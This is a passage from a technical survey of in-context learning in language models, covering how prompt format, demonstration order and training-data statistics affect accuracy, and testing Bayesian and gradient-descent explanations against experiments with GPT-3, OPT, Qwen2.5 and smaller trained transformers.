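| IMDB, film reviews | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 |

The hypothesis holds well for topic classification but poorly for film reviews and tweets. Even when lower perplexity clearly correlates with higher accuracy, the prompts with the lowest perplexity may still perform poorly. On AG News, Bloom's average accuracy was 12.5 points lower with the three lowest-perplexity prompts than with the handwritten prompts, although choosing prompts this way raised accuracy by 2.3 points across all the tasks.

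Of these experiments, a word-translation task comes closest to testing format. Prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better scores than prompts without them. With OPT-175B, the correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.44 and −0.48 for every language across all prompts, but only −0.28 to −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks, so the use of quotation marks accounts for part of the correlation.

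But a prompt with low perplexity is not necessarily common in the training data. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data for their 108 AG News prompts and found only nine verbatim, too few to analyse. A prompt may be predictable because the training data contains many like it, or because it is specific and grammatical. A clear question could be easier both to predict and to answer, regardless of its frequency.

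The average also doesn't show which tokens matter. Suppose the tokens of a 40-token article have a surprisal of 3 nats each, and those of the question after it have 2 nats each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of 16.4 with a 10-token question and 14.4 with a 20-token question, though both questions are equally predictable per token. Gonen and colleagues found only weak correlations when they used length in place of perplexity, so length is not the main explanation for their results. But a single figure for the whole prompt still can't show whether a difference comes from a separator or from the words around it. For pairs of prompts that differ in a few crucial tokens, *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes calculating how much of the perplexity difference falls on those tokens.

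A more serious difficulty is that the most familiar prompts are largely the same across models, but the most accurate ones are not. In the classification tasks, OPT-175B and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. Familiarity can't easily explain why a format works well in one model but fails in another if it is equally familiar to both.

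Perplexity is even less helpful for explaining the effect of order. The training text almost certainly doesn't contain a particular set of demonstrations in any order, so one order can be more familiar than another only if it resembles a common pattern, such as a list sorted by label. If this resemblance determined which orders work, models trained on much the same text should do well with the same orders, but the two sizes of GPT-3 that Lu and colleagues compared did not.

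### Changing the data

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested how changing the training data affected what a model learned. They trained a 12-layer transformer on images instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class and one other class each appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were drawn at random from up to 1,600 classes.

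Every class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could solve the bursty sequences either by copying the label from the context or by memorising each class's label. Chan and colleagues then tested the models on two unfamiliar classes with randomly chosen labels, where only the context helps. The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the models did on this test and the worse they did at recalling memorised labels. Learning from context also improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and it required both bursty sequences and many classes. Natural text has both properties, since most words are rare and rare words cluster. The architecture mattered too, because recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the same data.

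Both strategies give the right answer on bursty sequences, so the statistics of the data determined which one the model learned. Order sensitivity could persist for a similar reason, if removing it would not have improved the model's predictions. Chan and colleagues put the test examples in random order and reported average accuracy, so they did not examine this possibility.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, studied parallel structures in real text, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 Small for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the last token in a later phrase. Where the increase was largest, they replaced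 that last token with a random one.

They then continued the pretraining of four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, on the altered text. The tests were nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. On average, accuracy above the level of guessing fell by 51.1%, compared with 1.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. These are the results for the three larger models, in points above guessing:

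| Text used for continued pretraining | Medium, 345M | Large, 744M | XL, 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Other long-range dependencies disrupted | 28.1 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Parallel structures disrupted | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

The models could still do the tasks. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples, disrupting parallel structures had almost the same effect as replacing random tokens. Repeated phrases also don't fully explain the effect on in-context learning. When the researchers preserved these phrases and disrupted only the other parallel structures, in-context learning accuracy still fell by 37.9% on average, and by 81.8% on the copying task.

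But this treatment does more than remove parallel structures. It keeps the template and puts a random token at the end, which teaches the model that an earlier phrase of the same kind is little help in predicting the next token. Chen and colleagues chose the method partly because it can undo what GPT-2 had already learned. Their result is strong evidence that training text can suppress in-context learning in a model that already has it, but weaker evidence that a model trained from scratch without parallel structures would fail to acquire it.

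The tests did not vary the order or format of the demonstrations either. Some of the parallel structures consist of punctuation and line breaks, and a model could plausibly learn from these that a newline separates items of the same kind. The data are less informative about recency. The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, which Chen and colleagues suggest may encourage models to use early context. However, two random positions in their 1,024-token windows would be about 341 tokens apart on average. Either parallel structures are no more common between neighbouring passages than between distant ones, or the detection method, which scored earlier phrases in batches of 128, was too coarse to show the difference.

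### Training a bias towards recent items

Other experiments have changed where the useful information lies in the training data. For *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B from random weights on two tasks using lists of 64 nouns. Free recall makes every position equally useful, and models trained only on this task recalled nearly everything and tended to start at the beginning of the list. The running-span task asked for the last one to seven items, so models needed the latest items most often. Models trained only on this task favoured recent items.

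Training on both tasks together is the most informative case. GPT-2's recall of the whole list became U-shaped, although every position counts equally in this task. The other task's demand for recent items had apparently affected it, and the proposal about ordinary text and prompts assumes a similar transfer. But each trial required both answers, so GPT-2 may have produced the last few items before recalling the whole list, which could make those items easier to recall again. Using separate trials would remove this problem. Llama still recalled the list almost perfectly after this training, but it now started from either end.

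A bias can also change direction after pretraining. The experiments in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) concern retrievers, which rank documents by their similarity to a question. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on documents with the answer near the beginning, near the end or anywhere. These are the ranking scores for Qwen3-0.6B, where 1 is perfect:

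| Position of the answer in the test document | Trained on early answers | Trained on late answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| 500–3120 | 0.407 | 0.702 |

Training on answers spread evenly through the documents gave flatter results. A retriever doesn't generate text, and fine-tuning on one task is far more uniform than pretraining, so we can infer little about language models in general from the size of the reversal. But the reversal does show that pretraining and the architecture together had not fixed the direction of the bias. The bias that Wu and colleagues trained into their small networks also appeared with classes the networks had never seen, so it was a bias toward certain positions and did not depend on particular content.

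### A gate that forms when copying is unrewarding

The strongest evidence that training data can determine which mechanism a model learns comes from models that Gao and Gao trained from scratch. They wanted to learn why pretrained models have a gate, the signal that lets reader heads copy a label when some label in the prompt has repeated. Their models had four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. The artificial language had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight classes. Each sentence consisted of three words that shared exactly one class, and each prompt had two to six demonstrations with labels newly drawn from a set of 32.

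The experiments used three kinds of training data. In the first, half of the prompts contained a repeated label, and the query's label always followed from the demonstrations. In the second, every prompt contained a repeated label. The third was like the first, except that when no label repeated, the correct answer was a random label that had not appeared in the prompt.

Copying raises the loss in that last case. If a prompt has four different labels, 28 others remain. A model that spreads its probability evenly over those 28 has a loss of 3.3 nats. If it gives 99% to a copied label and spreads the rest over the 28, its loss is 7.9 nats. To avoid this increase and still copy in the other cases, the model must detect whether a label has repeated.

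The table shows one run for each of the first two kinds of data and all four runs that learned the task with the third. A fifth run did not learn it. The last column shows how often a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow correctly separated new prompts with a repeat from those without one, where chance is 0.5:

| Training data | Margin without a repeat | Margin with a repeat | Detection of repeats |
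|---|---|---|---|
| Copying always works, both kinds of prompt | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.60 |
| Copying always works, repeats only | 10.3 | 10.4 | 0.54 |
| Copying fails without a repeat, run 1 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 0.93 |
| Copying fails without a repeat, run 2 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Copying fails without a repeat, run 3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 0.99 |
| Copying fails without a repeat, run 4 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 0.81 |

All six runs on the first two kinds of data had detection rates between 0.45 and 0.62. The gap in margins under the third kind is unsurprising, because the training data required it. In run 2, moving prompts along the internal signal's direction from "repeat" to "no repeat" cut the margin from 9.0 to 1.1, while a random change of the same size cut it to 5.8. Runs 1 and 3 each responded strongly to steering in only one direction. In run 4, steering had little more effect than a random change, so the causal evidence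 for a gate is weaker there than the headline result of four out of four suggests.

The three groups shared an architecture and a training objective, and all of them learned to store classes at the label tokens and read them back. Any of them could have developed a gate, but only the third kind of data made one useful, so the experiment shows selection by the data. Longer training can't explain the gap in margins. Most runs on the third kind of data lasted twice as long as the runs in the other groups, but run 4 was as short as those and still had the gap.

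The experiment doesn't show that natural text selects the gate for the same reason. Gao and Gao suspect that ordinary text seldom rewards copying a label that has not repeated, but they did not measure how often it does. They also examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model trained on real text. In the first three checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter version, the model gave a label on 60 to 73% of prompts without a repeat, compared with 3 to 17% in the last three. The change came between 315 and 839 billion tokens of training. Training on real text evidently can make a model less likely to give a label on such prompts, but each figure comes from only 30 prompts, and we can't tell from checkpoints which part of the text was responsible.

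A gate is also different from order or format sensitivity, and Gao and Gao did not report how shuffling or a new separator affected the small models. When they briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the readers became about three times as important, whether the training prompts were long or short, but the brake heads stayed as strong as before. The origin of the brake heads therefore remains unexplained.

### Varying how often a format occurs

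None of these experiments changes how often a format occurs in pretraining and then measures format sensitivity. A useful test would change only one use of a symbol, because exchanging two separators throughout the text would simply exchange the models' preferences. Researchers could take passages that pair questions with answers or terms with definitions, and put an arrow between the members of 1%, 10% or 50% of the pairs, removing arrows elsewhere to keep the total constant. If training on the symbol in any role is enough, a model's accuracy on prompts with arrows should be the same in all three cases. If the model needs training on arrows between paired items, accuracy should rise with the percentage.

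The same models could show whether variety in the training text makes a model less sensitive to the choice of separator. If frequency is the cause, a model trained on text that uses many separators equally often should have similar accuracy with each of them. Each version of the text would need several training runs, since the best format may vary between runs even with identical data. Su and colleagues' fine-tuning with random separators is not a substitute, because their models had already learned from ordinary text.

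Recency is harder to isolate, because a model can't learn language from text in which neighbouring words no longer predict each other. Researchers could leave sentences intact and shuffle only larger units whose order carries no meaning, such as table rows or dictionary entries. They could also add passages in which a distant entry is as useful as the nearest one. After training, they would test the models on every order of a fixed set of demonstrations and record the average preference for the last label and how often individual answers change. If the preference disappeared but the answers still changed, the recency pattern in ordinary text would explain the average bias but not most of the order sensitivity.

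## The Bayesian account and the order invariance it predicts

A model that predicts text well has to infer the kind of text from its context, because a recipe and a biography continue in different ways. On the Bayesian account, in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. The demonstrations are evidence about the task, and the model weights each possible task by how well that task fits the demonstrations. The standard form of this account implies that the order of the demonstrations makes no difference.

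### Inferring a concept from the prompt

According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the account began with Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "short biography", which determines how its words tend to follow one another. A model that has learned the distribution of documents exactly then predicts

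$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

The first factor is the prediction under one concept, and the second is the posterior, the probability of that concept given the prompt. Suppose the foo/bar prompt has only two possible concepts, "foo marks pleasant sentences" and "foo marks unpleasant sentences", which start out equally probable. If each demonstration is four times as probable under the first concept as under the second, four demonstrations make the first concept 256 times as probable as the second, and its prediction dominates.

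Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though. A biography doesn't jump from "Albert Einstein was German" to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", so each transition between demonstrations is improbable and can favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still converges on the best label as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that each demonstration gives more evidence for the right concept than the transitions can give against it.

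This condition allows format sensitivity. If each demonstration favours the right concept by 0.8 nats and each separator favours a wrong one by 0.3, ten demonstrations give the right concept a lead of 5 nats. If each separator instead favours the wrong concept by 1 nat, the right concept is 2 nats behind after ten demonstrations, and further demonstrations widen the gap. The numbers are invented, but they show why a Bayesian model could be sensitive to separators, since the separators are part of the evidence.

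Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) make a stronger-sounding claim in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They study prompts that each come from a randomly drawn regression problem, with examples that are independent once the problem is fixed. In this setting, a model's expected squared error is the sum of its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even with that prediction. This holds for any architecture, so the best possible predictor is always the Bayesian one.

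Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on how close a trained transformer comes to the Bayesian prediction, but only for a simplified transformer that averages the features of its examples with equal weights, and so has no access to their order. They chose this design because the Bayesian prediction ignores order. In their experiments, a GPT-2-style model trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear problems tracked the Bayesian error closely and needed about three examples to identify the type of problem. They did not test whether reordering the examples changed its predictions.

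### Why the order drops out

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the demonstrations, each an input with its label. If they are independent once the task is fixed, the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)$$

Reordering the demonstrations only reorders the factors of the product, so the product, the posterior and the prediction for the query all stay the same. The order of words within a demonstration can still matter, because each demonstration is a single factor.

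In the simplest case there are no inputs, only a list of labels that are 1 with an unknown probability $\theta$. Suppose every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After the labels 1, 1, 0, the probability that the next label is 1 is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^2 (1-\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^2 (1-\theta)\, d\theta} = \frac{1/20}{1/12} = 0.6$$

In general, the probability that the next label is a 1 is the number of 1s plus one, divided by the number of labels plus two. For two 1s and one 0, this gives 3/5. In the order 1, 1, 0, the probability starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. In the order 0, 1, 1, it moves from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. The intermediate predictions differ, but the final prediction is the same.

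Majority-label bias is therefore partly compatible with this account, because a label's frequency in the prompt is evidence that the label is common. Recency bias is incompatible with it, because the Bayesian prediction is the same for every order. For the same reason, an approximately Bayesian model may show a little order sensitivity, but the variance of its predictions across orders can't exceed their mean squared distance from the Bayesian prediction. If enough training brings a model as close to that prediction as Wakayama and Suzuki's bound allows, its order effects must also be small on prompts like those it learned from.

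### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A sequence is exchangeable if it has the same probability in every order. Under the uniform prior, the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence 0, 1, 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a model under which sequences of any length are exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over $\theta$ and independent observations given $\theta$.

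Exchangeability is hard to test directly, because even ten demonstrations have 3.6 million orders. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test one of its consequences instead, the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1$$

After 1, 1, 0, the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.6. If it samples a label from its own prediction and adds it to the list, the next prediction rises to 4/6 after a 1, which has probability 0.6, and falls to 3/6 after a 0, which has probability 0.4. The average is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. The sampled label came from the model itself and adds no information about the world, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average. If the prediction rose to 0.75 after a 1 and fell to 0.5 after a 0, the average would rise to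 0.65.

Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, so a model that violates it can't be making exact Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data. The converse doesn't hold, and a model can pass even a perfect martingale test while having a strong recency bias. For example, suppose a predictor starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each label it receives. Its average prediction never drifts, because the expected value of the next label is the current prediction. Yet it gives 0.44 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.81 after 0, 1, 1.

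### Testing for drift in Llama 2, Mistral and GPT models

Falck and colleagues had six models continue lists of random data. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The data were binary labels, numbers from a normal distribution, or short texts stating whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. The researchers stated in the prompts that the observations were independent draws from the same distribution.

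They used two diagnostics for the martingale property. One compares the averages of the first and second halves of a continuation, which should be equal apart from chance. The other checks whether a sampled value is as strongly related to the next value as to later ones. They compared the results with 95% intervals from a simulated Bayesian model, which for binary labels used the same uniform prior as the example above.

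| Data | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | half of the observed data | mostly within the intervals, except GPT-4 |
| Binary labels | twice the observed data | more frequent deviations |
| Normal, mean −1 | half of the observed data | clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptom and disease | half of the observed data | deviations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models reported |

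A third diagnostic checked whether uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The deviations in long continuations are the weaker part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. With 50 observations, the short continuations had 25 steps and the long ones 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step would affect 22% of the short continuations and 63% of the long ones. A model could be almost Bayesian at each step and still fail the longer test. The results on normal and medical data are more convincing, because the models failed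 on short continuations, and Falck and colleagues had removed outlying continuations before computing the statistics.

These experiments also don't measure order sensitivity. Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observations for each continuation so that a single statistic could summarise every order. This was sensible for testing drift, but it averages out the differences between orders that Lu and colleagues measured.

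### When a Bayesian should attend to order

One reply to this evidence is that text isn't exchangeable. The product of likelihoods is the same in any order only because the Bayesian account assumes independent demonstrations. If each label depends on the one before it, the factors become $p(z_i \mid z_{i-1}, \theta)$, and reordering the demonstrations changes them. Wakayama and Suzuki acknowledge that the Bayesian prediction can depend on order when the examples in a prompt depend on one another.

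Suppose each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. The probability of a 1 is 0.2 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.8 after 0, 1, 1. A Bayesian who knows this rule also fails the martingale test. After 0, 1, 1, the next label is 1 with probability 0.8, but the one after that is 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The prediction should drift like this because the influence of the last label fades with distance.

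Multiplying a language model's successive predictions gives a probability for every sequence, and each prediction is the correct conditional probability under that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a violation rules out any reasonable form of probabilistic conditioning. A violation shows that the model does not treat positions as interchangeable, although they wrote in their prompts that it should.

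Xie and colleagues found order sensitivity in a setting where the Bayesian answer depends on order. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state determines each token and the next state depends only on the current one. They trained a four-layer transformer on this text and tested it on all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set.

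In such text, the separator doesn't completely reveal the hidden state, so some information about one demonstration carries over to the next. The likelihood of the prompt is therefore only approximately a product over demonstrations, and Xie and colleagues' proof allows for a bounded error at each join. Some of the order effect could be correct inference. But the four-layer transformer was also a poor fit, and its errors could account for much of the variation. With 64 longer demonstrations it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 85% for a 16-layer transformer and 96% for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

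Xie and colleagues do not compare the transformer's answer with the exact Bayesian answer for each order, although the exact answers would take little compute with only five known concepts. If the exact answers varied across the 24 orders in the same way as the transformer's, the sensitivity would support the Bayesian account, but if they hardly varied, it would come from the model's failure to approximate them.

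### What the reply would rule out

Any pattern of order effects is correct under some distribution of text, so an appeal to non-exchangeable text can account for any pattern unless it restricts that distribution. The explanation is testable only if it specifies which dependence the model has learned and how evidence in the prompt should change the model's reliance on it.

For example, suppose a model gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses. One is that the labels are independent, with a uniform prior on the probability of a 1, and the other is that they come in runs, with a repeat probability of 0.8. After three labels the evidence barely distinguishes the hypotheses, and order has a large effect. The probability that the next label is a 1 is 0.40 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.70 after 0, 1, 1. With twenty labels, ten of each kind, a random shuffle is expected to produce nine matches among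 the 19 neighbouring pairs. If the labels have that many matches, the probability of the runs hypothesis falls to 2.6%, and which label comes last changes the prediction by less than two percentage points. If the same twenty labels are sorted, with all the 0s before the 1s, the runs hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and the probability that the next label is a 1 is close to 0.8.

A rational model of this kind should therefore be sensitive to order in short or sorted prompts, and much less so in long shuffled ones. Some shuffles contain long runs by chance, so the effect would disappear gradually. The decline that Chung and colleagues found in classification fits this prediction, although other explanations also predict it. A strong preference for the last label that persisted through hundreds of shuffled demonstrations would count against the reply, at least for this kind of dependence.

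Lu and colleagues found that two sizes of GPT-3, trained on much the same text, did well with different example orders. A dependence on order learned from text also can't easily explain this difference. Approximation errors specific to each model are a more likely cause.

### The cost of an order effect in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, which they have since revised. They accept that language models do not make exact Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much the violations reduce accuracy, measured in code length.

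If a model gives probability $q$ to the label that occurs, encoding that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. Suppose the Bayesian prediction $b$ is correct and a model predicts $q$ instead. On average, the model needs this many extra bits per label:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q) = \sum_y b(y) \log_2 \frac{b(y)}{q(y)}$$

Let $q^g$ be the prediction when the demonstrations are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average prediction over orders. Chlon and colleagues show that

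$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The left side is the expected loss from using one random order. The first term on the right is the loss after averaging over orders, and $J$ is the additional loss from not averaging. $J$ is zero when order makes no difference.

Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.6 and a model predicts 0.4 in one order and 0.8 in the other. The predictions average to the Bayesian answer, so the excess code length is just $J$, or 0.13 bits per label. The Bayesian prediction has a code length of 0.97 bits per label. This measure therefore penalizes order effects lightly, since one that reverses the model's answer adds only 14% to the code length.

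Chlon and colleagues measured the excess code length of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on lists of random labels for which they could compute the Bayesian prediction. After 256 binary labels, the excess was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four possible labels, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions so that no label could have zero probability. They also prove that a small excess limits how much predictions can vary between orders, but under that bound, an excess of 0.020 bits still allows the predictions for two random orders to differ by about 17 percentage points in root mean square. The actual difference may be much smaller, but it can't be determined from the code length alone.

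The fit is also looser with few examples. After four examples, with four possible labels, the models' order-averaged predictions were 0.12 to 0.13 bits from the Bayesian ones, compared with 0.005 after 256. They were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any label that hasn't appeared. But they were about as close to the predictions obtained by adding one to each count, which is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior would do. The results support some form of smoothed counting but make it hard to distinguish one prior from another.

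An activation-patching experiment supports the counting interpretation. Chlon and colleagues found a four-dimensional subspace of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream that differed between prompts with different label counts. Copying the activations in this subspace from one prompt to another at layer 24 restored 88% of the difference in logits, while copying random directions restored none. The model therefore represents and uses label counts, the order-independent information a Bayesian would need, even though its final prediction also depends on order.

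### Tracing the deviation to positional encodings

Chlon and colleagues attribute the remaining order effect to the positional encodings. In Qwen2.5-7B, they kept the weights and tokens the same but restarted the position numbers at every demonstration. The encodings still showed the order of words within a demonstration but no longer showed which demonstration came first. On a label-prediction task with 16 demonstrations, the variance across orders fell by a factor of 21, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. The model's loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats.

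When they gave each demonstration a random offset instead, the variance did not fall. In a control task where the first demonstration was the relevant one, restarting the position numbers raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, so the model relies on the same position information when a task requires it. These results are good evidence that the position encodings account for most of the order effect in the label-prediction task. The causal mask stayed in place throughout, so it could still cause the remaining variance.

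Chlon and colleagues' second experiment supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. They trained small four-layer transformers on random binary sequences, with four types of positional encoding or none. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error. With encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that exchangeability fails because of the encoding, not the architecture.

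But the design guaranteed the zero, because without encodings these models pool information in a way that doesn't depend on order. A four-layer model with a causal mask would still be sensitive to order, as the two-layer example earlier showed. The experiment shows that encodings can introduce order sensitivity where there was none, but because it excluded the mask's effect, it can't show that the mask contributes nothing in a language model.

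The variances with positional encodings are also thousands of times smaller than in Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison, but a transformer can evidently have positional encodings without large order effects. The small models learned from data in which order was irrelevant, and their predictions hardly depended on it.

### Averaging over orders

Chlon and colleagues also tested whether averaging helps on ordinary benchmarks. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions, with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders, and averaged the predicted probabilities across orders. The average loss fell from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats, a small but statistically clear improvement. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. The probability of the correct answer had a typical standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. Of the 359 questions that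 the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order.

Averaging over orders reduced the loss more in other tests. On multiple-choice arithmetic word problems, averaging eight orders lowered the loss from 1.54 to 1.49 nats and left accuracy near 43%. When the prompts contained passages of evidence in varying orders, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B.

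None of these benchmarks has a known Bayesian prediction to compare with. Averaging predictions over orders can't give a higher loss than the mean loss over the same orders, whatever the model, because the logarithm is concave. The results measure how much worse the model predicts with a particular order than with averaging, and on MMLU the difference is small. They don't show that the averaged prediction is Bayesian.

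Even a close match between the average and the Bayesian prediction can be misleading. The next table gives the probability of a 1 after two 1s and a 0 for three predictors from the examples above:

| Order | Bayesian, independent labels | Bayesian, labels in runs | Moves halfway to each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
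| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The predictor that favors runs has the same average as the one that treats labels as independent, although their predictions differ in every order. The predictor that moves halfway to each label does no inference about $\theta$ and still averages 0.65. Averaging over all orders makes any predictor insensitive to order, so an order-insensitive average is no evidence for the Bayesian account. The match is informative only if it holds across many different counts, as it approximately does in Chlon and colleagues' experiments with long lists.

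Averaging therefore replaces Xie and colleagues' claim with a different one rather than defending it. Their account concerned the prediction a model makes from the prompt it receives, which normally presents the demonstrations in only one order. Chlon and colleagues claim that such a prediction is, on average, nearly as good as the Bayesian one. That can be true even if many individual answers depend on the order, provided that in most of those cases the model gave the leading answers nearly equal probabilities.

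## The gradient-descent account and the order invariance it predicts

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. Each step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. In late 2022, three groups proposed that a transformer does something equivalent with the demonstrations in its prompt. In their view, the transformer's weights stay fixed, but its activations act like a smaller model that learns from the demonstrations as they pass through the layers. In its simplest form, this account implies that the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, as the Bayesian account does for independent demonstrations.

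### A gradient step as a sum over demonstrations

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose the smaller model is linear, so it predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input vector $x$, and its error on $n$ demonstrations is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

If the weights start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives new weights $w_1$ and a prediction for the query's input $x_q$:

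$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i, \qquad w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without the softmax can compute the second sum. Its key at each demonstration is $x_i$, its value is $y_i$, its query vector is $x_q$, and its output matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/n$.

Suppose that in the foo/bar prompt foo is +1, bar is −1, and the query's similarities to the four demonstrations are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the prediction is (−0.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35, which favours foo. Shuffling the demonstrations only reorders the terms, so the prediction stays at 0.35. Order still has no effect after further steps, because the gradient at every step is again a sum over all the demonstrations. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer performs one step, and every demonstration can attend to every other.

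With a single step, the gradient-descent account is hard to distinguish from retrieval, because the prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the query. A reader head does roughly the same thing at the label tokens. The two accounts differ only when later steps correct the errors that the first step leaves.

The construction puts each input and its label in one token, but a real prompt puts them in separate tokens. von Oswald and colleagues show that an extra attention layer can join them using positional encodings. Two-layer models that they trained on separate tokens matched the loss of one gradient step rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer doing the joining. The construction therefore depends on the order of tokens within a demonstration, but not on the order of the demonstrations.

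### What models trained on regression compute

A construction shows only what a transformer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues tested what training produces. They trained single linear-attention layers on regression problems with ten examples each. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, even for inputs outside the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for linear regression data, the best weights for such a layer implement one gradient step. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer, using a sum over demonstrations that again doesn't depend on their order.

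Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied models closer to a language model, with softmax attention, MLPs and a causal mask. They trained these on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook algorithms. A 16-layer model agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error exactly. It agreed much less closely with one gradient step on all the examples, or with a single pass that updated on one example at a time. One-layer models were closer to a gradient step than to the other algorithms, but still did not match it well.

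Ordinary least squares also ignores the order of the examples, so the 16-layer model can't be very sensitive to order if its predictions stay close to the least-squares ones. For almost any number of examples, the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions was below about 1% of the variance of the labels. The predicted order invariance therefore holds approximately in these models, despite the causal mask. But they learned only from regression problems, in which order carries no information.

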